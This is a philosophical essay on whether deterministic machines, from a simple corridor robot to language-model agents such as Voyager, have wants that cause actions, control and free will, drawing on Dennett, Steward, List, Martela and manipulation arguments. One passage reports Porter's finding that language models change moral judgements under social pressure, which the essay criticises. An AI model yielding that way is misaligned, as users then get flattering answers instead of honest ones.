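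Drescher would take only the opaque box. He thinks it makes sense to do so for the sake of the million, which would be there if he took one box, even though his choice wouldn't cause it to be there. He applies the same reasoning to the Prisoner's Dilemma, even when the players aren't copies of each other. If both are good at solving such problems, each can predict the other's answer by working out his own, just as we can predict what someone else will get for a sum by doing it ourselves. He admits he has no satisfactory treatment of imperfect reasoners.

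A causal decision theorist replies that the million is already in the box or it isn't, and in either column of the table, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. People who take one box do leave richer, but only because the predictor rewards people it expects to choose badly, like an examiner who gives students marks only for wrong answers. Drescher answers that the students don't know about the unfair marking, whereas you know how the predictor works and can take it into account. The causal theorist can respond that it is too late for that. She would gladly turn herself into someone who takes one box before the prediction, because that would cause the million to be there, but once the box is closed, leaving the $1,000 behind only loses her $1,000.

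Drescher's position is harder to accept when both boxes are transparent. He thinks even someone who can see the million should leave the $1,000, because if she took both boxes, the million wouldn't be there. He points out that people who would take both never see the million. But he concedes that a fully convincing argument would need a theory of what "would be" true if one acted differently, and he doesn't have one. The five-and-ten problem and *Troll Bridge* show how hard it is to supply such a theory for a program that reasons about itself.

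The dispute over which consequences a program should count when it compares its actions doesn't cast doubt on whether its wants have effects. Suppose a program reasons as Drescher recommends and wants as much money as possible, and the predictor scans its code and simulates it perfectly. If, before the scan, an engineer had changed the program to want as little money as possible, it would have taken both boxes, and the predictor would have left the opaque box empty. So the want helps cause the million to be in the box, by an ordinary causal route through the scan, even though the later act of taking the box doesn't.

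## What control requires

A want can have effects that its owner doesn't control. For example, a climber's want to be rid of the man on his rope might loosen his grip, but he would have no more control over his hand than if a wasp had stung it. So someone could accept that a deterministic machine's wants have effects and still doubt that the machine controls anything.

Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, points out that causing something is different from controlling it, using the examples of ballistic trajectories and remote control. A gun crew causes a shell to land where it does, but can't correct its path once it has left the barrel. A drone pilot can keep making corrections because she keeps getting information about what each push on the joystick has done.

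### Three strengths of control

The weakest kind of control is feedback control, which requires only negative feedback. A thermostat has it, as does a torpedo that uses negative feedback to steer towards a ship. The corridor robot has it too, since it reads its cell number before each move. If someone swaps the robot's motor wires, it loses feedback control because each correction makes the error larger.

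In 1984, Dennett proposed a more demanding definition, on which a controller can drive the thing it controls into whichever of that thing's normal states the controller wants. Feedback isn't enough for this. In an example from a forum post by tsvibt (2022), someone sets a heating thermostat to 90°F and switches on a window air conditioner. The air conditioner makes the furnace work harder, but the room gets hot anyway. The corridor robot comes closer to meeting Dennett's definition, because it gets itself to cell 0 or cell 6, whichever its register holds. If the register could hold any number from 0 to 6, the same program would take the robot to any cell in the corridor.

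The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza described a stronger kind, guidance control, in their work on moral responsibility. An agent has guidance control over an action if the process that produces the action is the agent's own and responds to reasons. The process must recognise reasons in a pattern that other people can make sense of. There must also be at least one possible situation in which it meets a sufficient reason to do something else, and does that for that reason. (Whether a process is the agent's own depends on its history, including where its goals came from.)

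Guidance control doesn't require open alternatives. In one of Fischer and Ravizza's examples, a learner driver steers right in a car with dual controls. If she had tried to go left, her instructor would have steered right. The car would have gone right either way, but the learner still guided it.

The corridor robot has little or no guidance control. If cell 6 were on fire, the robot would compute the same distances and roll into the flames. A language-model agent comes much closer to having guidance control. If a user asks it to book the cheapest flight, and it finds that this flight lands after the user's meeting, it may well check with the user before booking. It can also consider an objection that its builders didn't anticipate.

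It is unclear whether language models respond to reasons or to anything worded like a reason. In the grid experiments by Okcu and colleagues, telling the model that another move was correct, without giving a reason, often changed its choice. But the model was fairly small, and people are suggestible too. Language-model agents seem to have feedback control and Dennett's kind of control over, for example, the program they are writing. They also seem to have guidance control to varying degrees, which researchers would have to measure.

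None of these definitions includes indeterminism. Dennett and the philosopher Keith Frankish imagine moving a drone pilot's controls onto the drone one step at a time, until the drone is the only agent controlling it. This might take a lot of machinery, but it's hard to see which step would require indeterminism.

Dennett's definition also implies that the distant past doesn't control anyone. If determinism is true, the state of the universe a billion years ago fixes what happens now, but it doesn't want anything and gets no information about how things are turning out.

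### Being caused and being compelled

Even so, determinism can make us feel as if something is forcing us. In *Freedom, Compulsion, and Causation*, Ismael (2007) traces this feeling to how we learn about causes by pushing, kicking and throwing things. When we hear that physical laws are deterministic, we imagine a push that began with the universe and now moves our limbs.

The laws of physics are equations that relate the state of the whole world at one time to its state at another, and nothing in them corresponds to this push. In Newtonian physics, the later state fixes the earlier one just as the earlier fixes the later, yet nobody feels that tomorrow is forcing them to do what they do today.

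Ismael thinks the sense of a push comes from repeatedly acting and observing the results. She imagines a parent in a video arcade who is resting a hand on a console. The parent notices that the hand's restless movements change something on the screen, experiments with the knobs and pedals, and soon feels present in the game. We have had far more practice with our own arms, so it seems to us that an arm *has to* move when we decide to move it. We then project this experience onto the relations between events in general.

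Explaining how a belief arose doesn't show that it is false, but physics doesn't support this one. Ismael's point about the two directions of time, however, doesn't apply to the robot's code. A robot in cell 6 with 6 in its register may have been in cell 5 or cell 6 one step earlier, so the code determines the robot's future but not its past.

The robot's movement can be caused without being compelled. If someone drags the robot left while its wheels spin to the right, it goes left whatever its register holds, which is compulsion in the ordinary sense. When it rolls right under its own power, a 0 in the register would have sent it left. Both movements have sufficient causes, but only the second depends on what the robot wants.

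Some compulsions work through wants. A man who can't stop washing his hands does what he wants, at least in the sense of "want" used here, and would stop if the want went away. He seems to lack guidance control, since he goes on washing when his skin bleeds and he can see that it's doing him harm. The corridor robot is like him in this respect, but determinism isn't the reason, since a program that also took fires into account would be just as deterministic.

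Ismael's analysis leaves the consequence argument untouched, because that argument depends on what the past and the laws entail and doesn't need a push.

### What chance does to control

Chance is unlikely to restore any control that determinism seems to take away, because it weakens the goal's effect on the robot's moves. Suppose that on a fraction ε of its moves, the robot ignores the distances and picks at random among left, right and staying put. From cell 3, it then goes right with probability (1 − ε) + ε/3 if the register holds 6, and ε/3 if it holds 0. The difference, 1 − ε, is a simple measure of how much the goal matters to the move, and it shrinks as ε grows.

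| Random moves | Goes right from cell 3 if the goal is 6 | Goes right from cell 3 if the goal is 0 | Difference (percentage points) | Reaches cell 6 in three moves if the goal is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 0% | 100 | 100% |
| one in ten | 93.3% | 3.3% | 90 | 81% |
| half | 66.7% | 16.7% | 50 | 30% |
| all | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 | 4% |

When one move in ten is random, the goal explains less of what the robot does, and the robot is worse at getting what it wants. The last column is close to Shepherd's measure of control in *The Contours of Control*. He holds an intention fixed, varies the circumstances, and counts how often the agent succeeds. If a man throws 100 darts at the bullseye and hits it 11 times, his degree of control over hitting it is 0.11. A bad batter who swings with his eyes shut may hit a home run, but he has almost no control over it, because he would have missed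 if the ball had come in slightly faster or lower.

Chance is sometimes useful. A rock-paper-scissors player who follows a pattern will lose to anyone who spots it. To avoid this, she only needs to keep her opponent from knowing her next move, and she can do that with pseudo-random numbers generated from a secret seed. Dennett argues that self-control requires keeping one's thinking private from would-be manipulators, and that many people have exaggerated this need into a desire for absolute unpredictability.

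The same reasoning applies to the lottery in a language model's output. The probability of each possible next piece of text *i* depends on a score *z*ᵢ that the model gives it:

P(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

*T* is a setting called the temperature. Suppose a model steering the corridor robot chooses only between "right" and "left". At a temperature of 1, it outputs "right" 90% of the time when the prompt asks for cell 6, and 10% of the time when the prompt asks for cell 0. Changing the goal in the prompt therefore changes the probability of "right" by 80 percentage points. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities are 75% and 25%, and the difference falls to 50 points. At 0.5, the difference rises to about 98 points.

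Taking a model's random numbers from radioactive decay instead of a seed wouldn't give the model any more control. If the probabilities are the same, its goal has just as much influence on what it does. Sampling can be useful, as when developers draw many answers and keep the best one, but then the control comes from the selection, and chance only supplies the answers to select from. An agent that sees the results of its commands can also often repair the damage from a bad draw.

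### Steward's case for an open future

The philosopher Helen Steward agrees that chance alone gives nobody control, but she thinks determinism would leave no room for action at all. Eagle, in *AJP Book Note*, sets out the argument of her book *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), which runs roughly as follows:

1. If determinism is true, the future isn't open.
2. If any animals move themselves, the future is open.
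3. Some animals move themselves.
4. So determinism is false.

Most people would accept that a dog moves itself, so the second premise is the controversial one. Steward defends it by saying that acting means settling something, such as whether one's leg moves now, and that nobody can settle what is already settled. If determinism is true, the state of the world long before the dog was born settled every movement of its legs, so the dog never acts.

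In an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, Steward explains this with a medieval distinction between one-way and two-way powers. Copper sulphate has a one-way power to dissolve, because it must dissolve when placed in water under the right conditions. A person has a two-way power to raise her arm, because in exactly the same conditions she can raise it or not. Steward thinks that only things with two-way powers really act. When iron rusts, we could say about equally well that the oxygen acts on the iron or that the iron acts on the oxygen, since neither could have done otherwise.

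Steward (2009), in *The Truth in Compatibilism and the Truth of Libertarianism*, argues that a two-way power is different from the robot's random move, using a case adapted from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Joe has excellent reasons to move in with his girlfriend and none against it, and he decides to do so. Steward concedes that it would do Joe no good to be able to decide *against* it at that moment with all his reasons unchanged, since that would only be a freedom to go mad. Instead, he needs the power not to make the decision at that moment. Using it would only have meant leaving the decision a bit longer, and people don't normally need a reason for that.

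This is a much more sensible demand, but it's not clear that it adds any control. A robot that fails to move one time in ten has an open future of roughly this kind. It still reaches its goal, a little later on average, which does no harm unless the timing matters. Steward would reply that Joe's delay is up to him, whereas the robot's is up to chance. But everything about Joe is the same until the moment he either decides or doesn't, so it's hard to say what he contributes that chance wouldn't. Stockdale (2024), in *Agency incompatibilism, luck, and intelligibility*, still ranks luck among the most formidable obstacles for libertarian theories.

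Steward doesn't think that everything alive can act. A paramecium is a single-celled creature whose swimming direction depends on a fairly small number of factors, such as the temperature and acidity of the water. Steward (2022), in *Animal Agency*, suggests that if such factors fix all its movements, it belongs in the same category as a robot or a self-driving car, because it has nothing left to settle. She thinks a cow can act because, although its instincts make it graze, it settles exactly how and when it crosses the field. Dennett, in his 2018 Nijmegen lectures, credits even bacteria and oak trees with a simple form of autonomy.

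An earlier paper also titled *Animal Agency* (Steward 2009) lists four marks of an agent. It can move its body, it has some form of subjectivity, it has at least simple mental states such as wanting and perceiving, and it settles some of its own movements. None of these requires a biological body, though Steward suspects that agency will turn out to be biological. She also cites psychologists who wrote in 1995 that robots adjust badly to obstacles, which would make it hard to credit robots with goals. The best machines no longer adjust badly, but even they would fail her fourth condition if code and inputs fixed their every movement.

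In a 2023 interview, Steward says that physical laws constrain what animals do without fully determining it, and she doubts that physics supports universal determinism. Even if she's right about animals, her view doesn't apply to ordinary programs, which are deterministic in practice.

Steward accepts that things in a deterministic world can cause other things, so her argument allows the robot's register to have effects. But she thinks that only an agent can literally have desires and intentions. If no deterministic machine is an agent, the 6 in the register can send the robot to cell 6 and still be a want only metaphorically. This is probably the best argument that such a machine can't really want anything, so it matters whether acting requires an open future.

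### Two ways of settling a matter

In *Agency and Incompatibilism*, Clarke objects that "settle" has more than one meaning. Suppose four dominoes stand in a row and someone knocks over the first. This may determine that the fourth will fall, but we can also say that the fall of the third settles whether the fourth falls. Steward had allowed for this use, but she held that nothing can settle a matter *at a particular time* if the matter was settled earlier.

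Clarke answers with an example about belief. He reads up on whether Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone in killing Kennedy, and makes up his mind. He settles what he believes at that moment, because he was undecided before. If determinism is true, conditions at the beginning of the world had already settled that he would come to believe it. But this is a different sense of "settled", so it doesn't contradict his having settled the matter when he made up his mind. Steward (2014), in *Replies to Randolph Clarke, John Bishop and Helen Beebee*, concedes that her appeal to time doesn't work as it stands.

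Eagle similarly thinks that when he acts, something else may settle the outcome, but only through his action. When the engineer switched the robot on, its state and code already guaranteed that it would go right from cell 3, but only because its program was going to compare 4, 2 and 3 and select "right". If a conveyor belt were going to carry the robot right whatever its program did, the outcome would also be fixed in advance, but the robot's selection would not affect it.

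This can't be all there is to action, since dominoes also settle things by being a step in a deterministic process. Compatibilists have to say what kind of step an action is. In *A Strong Compatibilist Account of Settling* (2013), Sean Clancy looks for the answer in the way outcomes depend on an agent's mental states. Steward (2013), in *Responses*, thinks his definition has a flaw, and suggests a better one on the compatibilists' behalf. An agent settles a matter at a certain time if three conditions hold:

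- The outcome would have been different if the agent's mental states at that time had been suitably different.
- It doesn't depend in this way on anyone's mental states at any later time.
- It is fixed from then on.

If we count the register's contents as a mental state, the robot, unlike a domino, can settle what it does. It settles whether it goes right from cell 3 when it makes that move, but it doesn't yet settle whether it will end up in cell 6, because a 0 in the register one step later would still turn it round.

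Steward doesn't accept that this is the settling that agency requires. She says our concept of agency is an empirical matter, and appeals to developmental psychology. In one experiment, seven-month-old infants looked longer when one object set another moving without touching it, which suggests surprise, but not when people did the same. In another, twelve-month-olds watched a circle jump over an obstacle to reach a larger circle. When the obstacle was gone, they looked longer if the circle still jumped than if it went straight.

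These experiments suggest that infants distinguish things that move themselves from things that don't, and expect the first kind to pursue goals efficiently. They don't show that infants think those things could have moved differently given the same earlier events. A deterministic robot that moved by itself and took the shortest route to its goal would presumably meet the same expectations.

Ismael offers a different explanation of why our own actions seem unsettled until we perform them. Someone who asks "What will I decide?" can't find the answer by looking at the evidence, because whatever she decides will be the right answer. She has to ask "What should I decide?" instead. This would be so even if determinism were true. Ismael's explanation doesn't cover why a cow's movements also look open to us, but that may be only because we don't know what the cow will do.

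Even if the ordinary concept of agency does include indeterminism, that part of the concept could be mistaken. Eagle compares the concept to that of a well-adapted animal. Before Darwin, people thought adaptation was the work of a designer. When they found out that no designer was needed, they went on calling animals well adapted. Similarly, if physicists discovered that deterministic laws govern every particle in our bodies, we would surely go on saying that people and dogs do things.

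### The disappearing agent

Steward also objects to the idea that wants cause actions. Clancy describes a man, Rufus, who boards a bus partly because he wants to save money on petrol. Steward asks what is left for Rufus to do if his wants and other states determine that he will board it. Those states seem to settle everything, and he seems to be only the place where it happens. Philosophers call this the problem of the disappearing agent.

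We can reply without dividing Rufus from his attitudes, just as nobody separates a hand from its fingers, thumb and palm. Clancy does divide him, into his attitudes and a separate part, "Rufus-the-agent", and Steward is right that this second part then has no clear job. The 6 in the corridor robot's register can't move anything alone. It needs the floor reading, the program and the wheels, and together these are the robot. Once we have described what they all do, there is no further job that the robot has failed to do.

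The worry is stronger when a person feels like a bystander to a want, as some addicts do. The philosopher David Velleman concluded that a full-blooded action involves a further motive, the desire to act in accordance with reasons, which fills the agent's role by adding its force to some of the other motives. If he is right, the agent's contribution is still a kind of causation by wants, and the addict's case differs because other motives override that desire. The corridor robot has no such desire, which is another way of seeing that it lacks guidance control.

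Steward also points to actions that don't seem to follow any particular want, such as absent-mindedly scratching an itch. Buckareff (2013), in *Helen Steward, A Metaphysics for Freedom*, replies that one lasting intention can guide many small movements. He may type the letter "r" without intending to type that letter, but his intention to type still guides his fingers. This explains typing better than scratching. Even if some actions don't come from wants, though, others still may.

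Another reply is that agents themselves can be fundamental causes of their actions. *No Easy Compatibilism* attributes this view to Ned Markosian, who thinks it gives compatibilists a powerful answer. Steward rejects combining agent causation with compatibilism, because she thinks an agent causes nothing if its properties already necessitate the outcome.

In Steward's own account, an agent's causing something is just a whole animal influencing its parts, and the firing of neurons realises everything the animal does. The animal need not know about those parts, just as a driver can move the clutch plates without knowing they exist. But she insists that nothing earlier may necessitate this influence. Otherwise, she thinks, the agent's contribution would come from the events that necessitated it, and theirs from still earlier events.

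But the register still did the steering even though an engineer typed the 6, just as Rufus still contributes even though his contribution has earlier causes. Steward could say that this makes Rufus a cause but not an agent. Her objection would then rest on her claim that action requires an open future, and it would give no independent reason to think that wants leave the agent with nothing to do.

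## Whether a machine whose wants are effective has free will

The number in the corridor robot's register determines which end of the corridor the robot reaches, but few people would say that the robot has free will. List's test provides one account of what it lacks.

### List's test

On List's account, a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- **Intentional agency:** it acts in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
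- **Alternative possibilities:** there are different courses of action it could take.
- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires and intentions are the difference-making causes of what it does.

List wants these conditions to match the distinctions that courts draw. Someone who plans a crime normally meets all three, unlike someone who causes harm while sleepwalking. He rejects stricter conditions, such as control over everything that shaped one's character, because judges never require that.

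He looks for the alternatives at the level of psychology, so a deterministic chip doesn't rule them out. He also argues that anyone who explains a system's behaviour by its goals already assumes it has alternatives. For example, a political scientist who explains why someone voted for one party assumes that the voter faced several options, compared them, and picked one.

List tests whether a system meets the conditions by asking whether treating it as a choosing agent explains its behavior clearly better than not doing so. The chess computer he discusses fails this test, but an AI system might pass if it were too complex to explain any other way in practice.

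The corridor robot also fails List's test. Its goal makes a difference to its moves, but a fourteen-row table predicts everything it does, and describing it as an agent weighing its options adds very little. So if the test is right, a machine can have a want that makes a difference without having free will.

One could reply that if we don't need to treat the robot as an agent, perhaps we shouldn't say it has wants either, because List applies the same standard to intentional agency.

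But List regards a good explanation as evidence of agency, not as what makes something an agent. He compares it to a driving licence, which indicates that someone can drive but doesn't give them the ability, and which some people who can drive don't have. Similarly, if we can explain what the robot does without mentioning its wants, that is only weak evidence that it has none. We have better evidence because we can open the robot up and find the register, which also fits List's own definition of a desire.

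The same kind of program could also run a delivery robot in a city with a million junctions. The register would hold the number of a junction, and the program would compare distances by road. A complete table would need a trillion rows, one for every combination of position and goal, so "it's going to the hospital" is a much better explanation than the table. It would be odd if the number in the register became a want only because the map got bigger. Even if we call only the delivery robot's number a want, the number in the small robot still steers it.

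The delivery robot is awkward for List too, because it seems to pass his test for free will but differs from the corridor robot mainly in the size of its map. He could reply that free will comes in degrees and that the delivery robot has very little. He could also say that the program's distance formula explains the robot's behavior simply, without mentioning choice. But the formula refers to the goal, and List himself doubts that such a formula eliminates choice.

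### Martela's argument about Voyager

List set out criteria but did not claim that any present system meets them. Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychologist at Aalto University in Finland, argued in 2025 that some do. His abstract, which appears in Ethical Psychology's *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025), discusses the examples of Voyager, a language-model agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional assassin drone.

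Voyager is an agent that uses a language model to play Minecraft, a game in which players explore a world, gather materials and make things from them. According to *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023), its long-term goal was "discovering as many diverse things as possible". *Voyager* (2023), the paper that introduced the agent, describes a part of the system that keeps proposing new tasks. The language model attempts each task by writing code, then tries again using reports of what happened in the game, any errors in the code, and a check on whether the task succeeded.

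Martela argues that the only viable way to explain how Voyager and Spitenik behave is to assume that they have goals, face alternatives, and act on their intentions. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Has Crossed a Philosophical Threshold*, he judged that they meet these conditions because their behaviour makes no sense unless they have goals, they choose differently in similar situations, and the goals encoded in them seem to guide their actions. He grants that they may have less freedom than humans over their overarching purposes, but considers this a difference of degree.

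There is a good case for explaining behavior by goals. If a player needs iron and has only a wooden pickaxe, we can predict that it will make a stone one first, because wooden pickaxes can't mine iron. Nobody could predict that by inspecting billions of learned numbers. But calling goals the "only viable" explanation is too strong, because we can explain why Voyager tries again after an error just by describing the loop that sends the error back to the model.

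The evidence that such a machine has alternatives is weaker. It may choose differently in similar situations only because the random seed was different. That doesn't establish that its psychological state left several actions open, which List requires.

Researchers could test for control directly instead of inferring it from how well an explanation works. They could replace Voyager's goal with "collect as much wood as possible" and leave everything else alone. Its behaviour would almost certainly change, because the goal affects which tasks the system proposes. Nobody can run this test on Spitenik, a hypothetical drone, so that example shows only what the criteria would imply about such a machine.

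Martela says these agents have "functional free will". In an interview for ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, he explains that something has it if, observing from outside, we can understand its behaviour only by assuming that it makes free choices. He doesn't claim that the agents are conscious or that they have "physical free will", which would require their intentions to alter physical causal chains.

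List thinks Martela's approach is broadly consistent with his own, but he wouldn't distinguish two kinds of free will. He worries that calling free will "functional" makes it sound like a lesser kind. In his view, free will applies only at the level of agents, not at the physical level.

Martela's distinction could also mislead people about wants, because altering a physical causal chain can mean two things. It can mean interrupting the chain from outside physics, which the robot's 6 doesn't do and human wants probably don't either. It can also mean just making a difference to what happens physically, which the 6 does. A machine can lack physical free will in the first sense while its wants still have physical effects.

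Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, makes a similar claim for language models that only answer questions. Porter set the temperature to zero, so the same prompt should always produce the same output, and gave the models moral dilemmas. Further prompts introduced personal relationships and social pressure, or asked the models to reconsider. Porter counts the resulting changes of judgement as responsiveness to reasons, and concludes that deterministic models have a degree of free will. But social pressure is usually a poor reason to change a moral judgement. A model that accepted every suggestion would also change its answers, so the test needs cases where a model should keep its answer.

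### Whether the test is about the machine

A test based on explanation may reveal more about the people explaining than about the machine. If researchers came to understand a language model as completely as we understand the corridor robot, they might no longer need to treat it as an agent. It would be strange if their research took away the model's free will, but List can answer that only the evidence for its free will would have changed. That answer is consistent, but it means explanation can't settle the question and we should look for the capacities themselves.

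We explain what a cartoon character does by what it wants, and the story is hard to follow otherwise. But its wants don't cause anything, because the animators decide what it does. van Lier and Muñoz-Gil note that the builders of the simulated town of Smallville compared its agents to animated Disney characters and said that the agents' behaviour didn't imply genuine agency. Both are designed to be believable, but only the agents have a memory that affects what they do. Deleting the sentence about the party from an agent's memory would change what it did next.

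The neuroscientist Paul Verschure also proposes to look at mechanisms. A chatbot can explain persuasively why it chose an answer, and he wants to know whether the process it describes helped produce the answer. The Brighter Side of News' *Free will is not an illusion* lists the six capacities he would look for:

- considering events beyond the immediate scene
- having needs and priorities of one's own
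- having several courses of action available
- applying rules to oneself
- keeping commitments over time
- experiencing an action as one's own

If some part of a system generates the options the system considers, disrupting that part should narrow those options in a predictable way. Most of the experimental work has not been done yet. The corridor robot would do badly on this list, since it looks only one move ahead and has no rules or commitments to weigh against its goal.

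The last of these capacities involves experience, which List leaves out. He thinks something could have free will without feeling anything, or have experiences without controlling anything. In *Choice Paralysis*, MacBride (2023) argues that leaving out experience makes List's agents unable to choose. To choose, an agent has to work out which option fits its beliefs and desires, so those states need definite content. MacBride follows philosophers who hold that experience gives mental states their content. On this view, the beliefs and desires of an agent without experience have indeterminate content, so the agent may never be able to choose. List could add experience to his account, but he accepts only what our best science supports, and science has had little success in explaining experience.

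The corridor robot gives this objection some force. Nothing obvious settles whether the 6 in its register stands for cell 6 or for the right-hand end of the corridor. An engineer could test between these interpretations by adding three cells on the right. The robot would still stop in cell 6, which would count against "the right-hand end". But other interpretations would remain, and perhaps no series of tests would leave only one.

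Yet the robot isn't stuck, because the program compares 4, 2 and 3 and sends it to the right whichever interpretation is correct. MacBride could say that the robot moves without choosing, because it doesn't understand what it is choosing between. If so, it lacks free will for another reason, but the register still determines where it goes.

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) raises a related objection against language models, arguing that moral responsibility requires an agent to treat its actions as its own commitments, which requires states that are about something *for the agent itself*. A thermometer's "22°C" is about the temperature only because people read it that way. Keshet thinks the same is true of a language model's text, and that drawing the next word at random does not make the model its author. Keshet applies the same argument to models that write out their reasoning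 and compare several answers, because they select by likelihood, consistency or an external score, without recognising reasons as reasons.

Keshet doesn't claim that free will requires indeterminism, and is right that a random draw isn't a choice. The thermometer is a poor comparison, though, because its reading doesn't control anything by itself. If someone connects it to a heater, the reading affects the room whether or not anyone looks at it. Keshet also relies on the claim that models learn to predict human text and don't generate their own during training. That is true of pretraining but not of the reinforcement learning that often follows. This doesn't prove that such models have commitments, but it weakens the argument that their training rules commitments out.

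A third criticism is that List has described something real and given it the wrong name. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by two philosophers of science in Tehran, distinguishes three levels:

| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Functional autonomy | pursuing fixed ends flexibly, without human intervention at each step |
| Robust free will | also being able to revise one's ultimate ends in the light of one's values |
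| Moral responsibility | also being sensitive to norms and able to reflect on one's reasons |

It puts all current AI systems at the first level, because it holds that revising ultimate ends requires consciousness and emotions such as guilt. It also warns that calling AI systems free would let developers avoid responsibility by saying the system decided.

Part of this criticism is based on a misreading of List. According to the criticism, he treats descriptions in terms of goals as convenient summaries with no causal power, but his third condition requires goals to be causes. He also treats free will as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, so developers couldn't use his account as an excuse. Martela makes this point with the example of a dog that attacks a child. We blame the dog and try to train it, but its owner is still responsible.

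The distinction between pursuing ends and revising them is more useful. Most people can ask whether what they have always wanted is worth wanting, but the corridor robot can't. An engineer could add a program that rewrites the register according to some other value, but someone would have chosen that value too. The Tehran critique follows the philosopher Robert Kane, who holds that a free agent must be the ultimate source of its own ends. On that view, a goal that a developer wrote isn't the machine's own, however cleverly the machine pursues it.

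### Goals that a designer set

Manipulation arguments try to show that people in a deterministic world are in the same position as a machine whose goals someone else chose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* gives their general form:

1. An agent whom someone manipulates into an action isn't free or responsible, even if the agent meets the conditions that compatibilists set.
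2. An agent whose action is determined doesn't differ in any relevant way from that manipulated agent.
3. So an agent whose action is determined isn't free or responsible.

Derk Pereboom supports this with four cases in which Professor Plum kills White for his own advantage. As the philosopher John Danaher explains in a summary for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the cases begin with obvious manipulation and differ in how much of it they involve. They have rough counterparts in AI:

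| Case | Why Plum decides to kill White | Counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | neuroscientists press a button that makes him more egoistic just before he deliberates | researchers steer its activations while it reads the options |
| 2 | neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason egoistically | developers build in a goal before it is first used |
| 3 | his household and community trained him to reason egoistically | developers reward it for pursuing the goal |
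| 4 | he grew up normally in a deterministic world | it acquires a goal from training that nobody intended |

Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum isn't responsible in the first case. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next could make Plum responsible, so Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either.

Alfred Mele's version needs only one intervention. A goddess, Diana, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of her deterministic world and its complete state, so she creates a zygote that will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Ernie lives an apparently normal life and does what she planned. If he isn't free, it's hard to see why someone whose zygote formed by chance and developed in exactly the same way would be.

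Developers create AI systems in roughly the way Diana creates Ernie, though no one can create a person that way. They build a system partly so that it will pursue certain goals, but they predict the results far less well than she does. So if the first premise is true, the goals that developers deliberately give their systems can't make those systems free or responsible.

The arguments depend on wants having effects. Plum has to act on his own desires, or he wouldn't meet the compatibilists' conditions and his case couldn't count against them. The button in the first case works by making him more egoistic, which would be pointless if his egoism didn't influence what he decided.

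### How compatibilists reply

Some compatibilists look for a relevant difference between the cases. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom describes Fischer's view that Plum is responsible in the second case but not in the first. On this view, the process that produces Plum's decision isn't his own when neuroscientists interfere directly, but it can be when they only design him at the start. Pereboom replies that the process seems about equally Plum's own in both cases.

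Whether Plum acts at all may depend on how much the neuroscientists do. If they controlled his brain at every moment, he might not be acting, much as the robot isn't selecting its moves when someone drives its motors by remote control. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency* argues that such interference removes intentional agency as well as freedom. But if an engineer types a new number into the register and walks away, the robot's own program still selects its moves.

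History may also matter for another reason. Cyr (2018), in *Carving a Life From Legacy*, observes that if we learned that someone had recently been brainwashed into thinking a terrible act was best, many of us would say the act wasn't free, even if the person fully endorsed it. In a similar example from Mele, manipulators give a kind woman, Sweet Sally, a killer's values. This seems wrong partly because they replaced the values she had. A newly built machine has no earlier values to replace, so it resembles Ernie more than Sally, but a trained model whose activations researchers steer is closer to Sally.

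Other compatibilists, notably Michael McKenna, accept that the cases are alike but draw the opposite conclusion, that if an ordinary person in a deterministic world can be responsible, so can a manipulated person with the same psychology. Yudkowsky takes this position in *Causality and Moral Responsibility* (2008), where an alien creates Lenin knowing that he will enslave millions. Yudkowsky thinks Lenin would still be a jerk, and so would the alien. A reader objected that most compatibilists distinguish manipulation from mere determinism, and that Yudkowsky had conflated the two.

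Mickelson (2015), in *The Zygote Argument Is Invalid*, suggests instead that Ernie may be unfree because he didn't create himself, not because the laws are deterministic. Nobody creates himself in an indeterministic world either, so on this reading the example supports the view that free will is impossible, rather than the view that determinism rules it out. If so, replacing a machine's seed with radioactive decay wouldn't give it free will.

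In *The Ultimate Source*, Yudkowsky argues that a decision doesn't need a single true source. If you run into a burning orphanage to save a child, and you wouldn't have done so had your parents raised you differently, that doesn't mean your parents made the decision instead of you. Every event has many causes. Kennedy's assassination even depended on no asteroid hitting Oswald first.

He adds that your present state "screens off" the past. If your parents had raised you differently but you had ended up with exactly the same brain outside the same orphanage, you would have done the same thing. Similarly, if the robot's register holds 6, it goes right from cell 3 whether an engineer typed the number on purpose, typed it by accident, or copied it from another robot.

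To be the ultimate source of your actions, you would need to have created your own past and character without being influenced by them. Yudkowsky thinks even a time machine wouldn't make this possible, because a woman who travelled back and built herself from atoms would still be acting on a character she already had.

This is a good answer to the objection that the designer's want is the real cause and the machine's want contributes nothing. It doesn't show that Plum deserves blame, because Plum's want could cause a killing even if Plum had no fair chance to avoid having that want.

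### What free-will sceptics deny

Pereboom concludes that Plum does not deserve blame, in the basic desert sense, in any of the four cases. He can still say that Plum killed White because Plum wanted the advantage, and he describes the cases that way.

The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky reaches a similar conclusion from the causes of behaviour. As Porter summarises his position, our choices are the inevitable result of a chain of causes that began before our birth, so we aren't their ultimate source. But this gives no reason to think that our wants aren't part of the chain. If a man's genes and childhood made him want revenge, and the want made him attack someone, then the want is one of the causes, and removing it would have prevented the attack.

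Some critics of free will explicitly accept that agents can affect what happens. A reader of *The Ultimate Source* who leaned towards denying free will complained that nobody had ever doubted that people have the sort of local control Yudkowsky described. *The Disutility of Indeterminism* criticises two defenders of libertarian free will. It agrees with them that naturally evolved agents have robust causal power, but disputes their claim that an open future would make those agents more responsible.

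So sceptics' comparison of choices to reflexes is coherent as a claim about who deserves blame, but false as a claim about causes. The same is true of machines. If the delivery robot knocks someone over on its way to the hospital, a sceptic can deny that the robot deserves blame and still agree that it was on that road because its register held the hospital's number.
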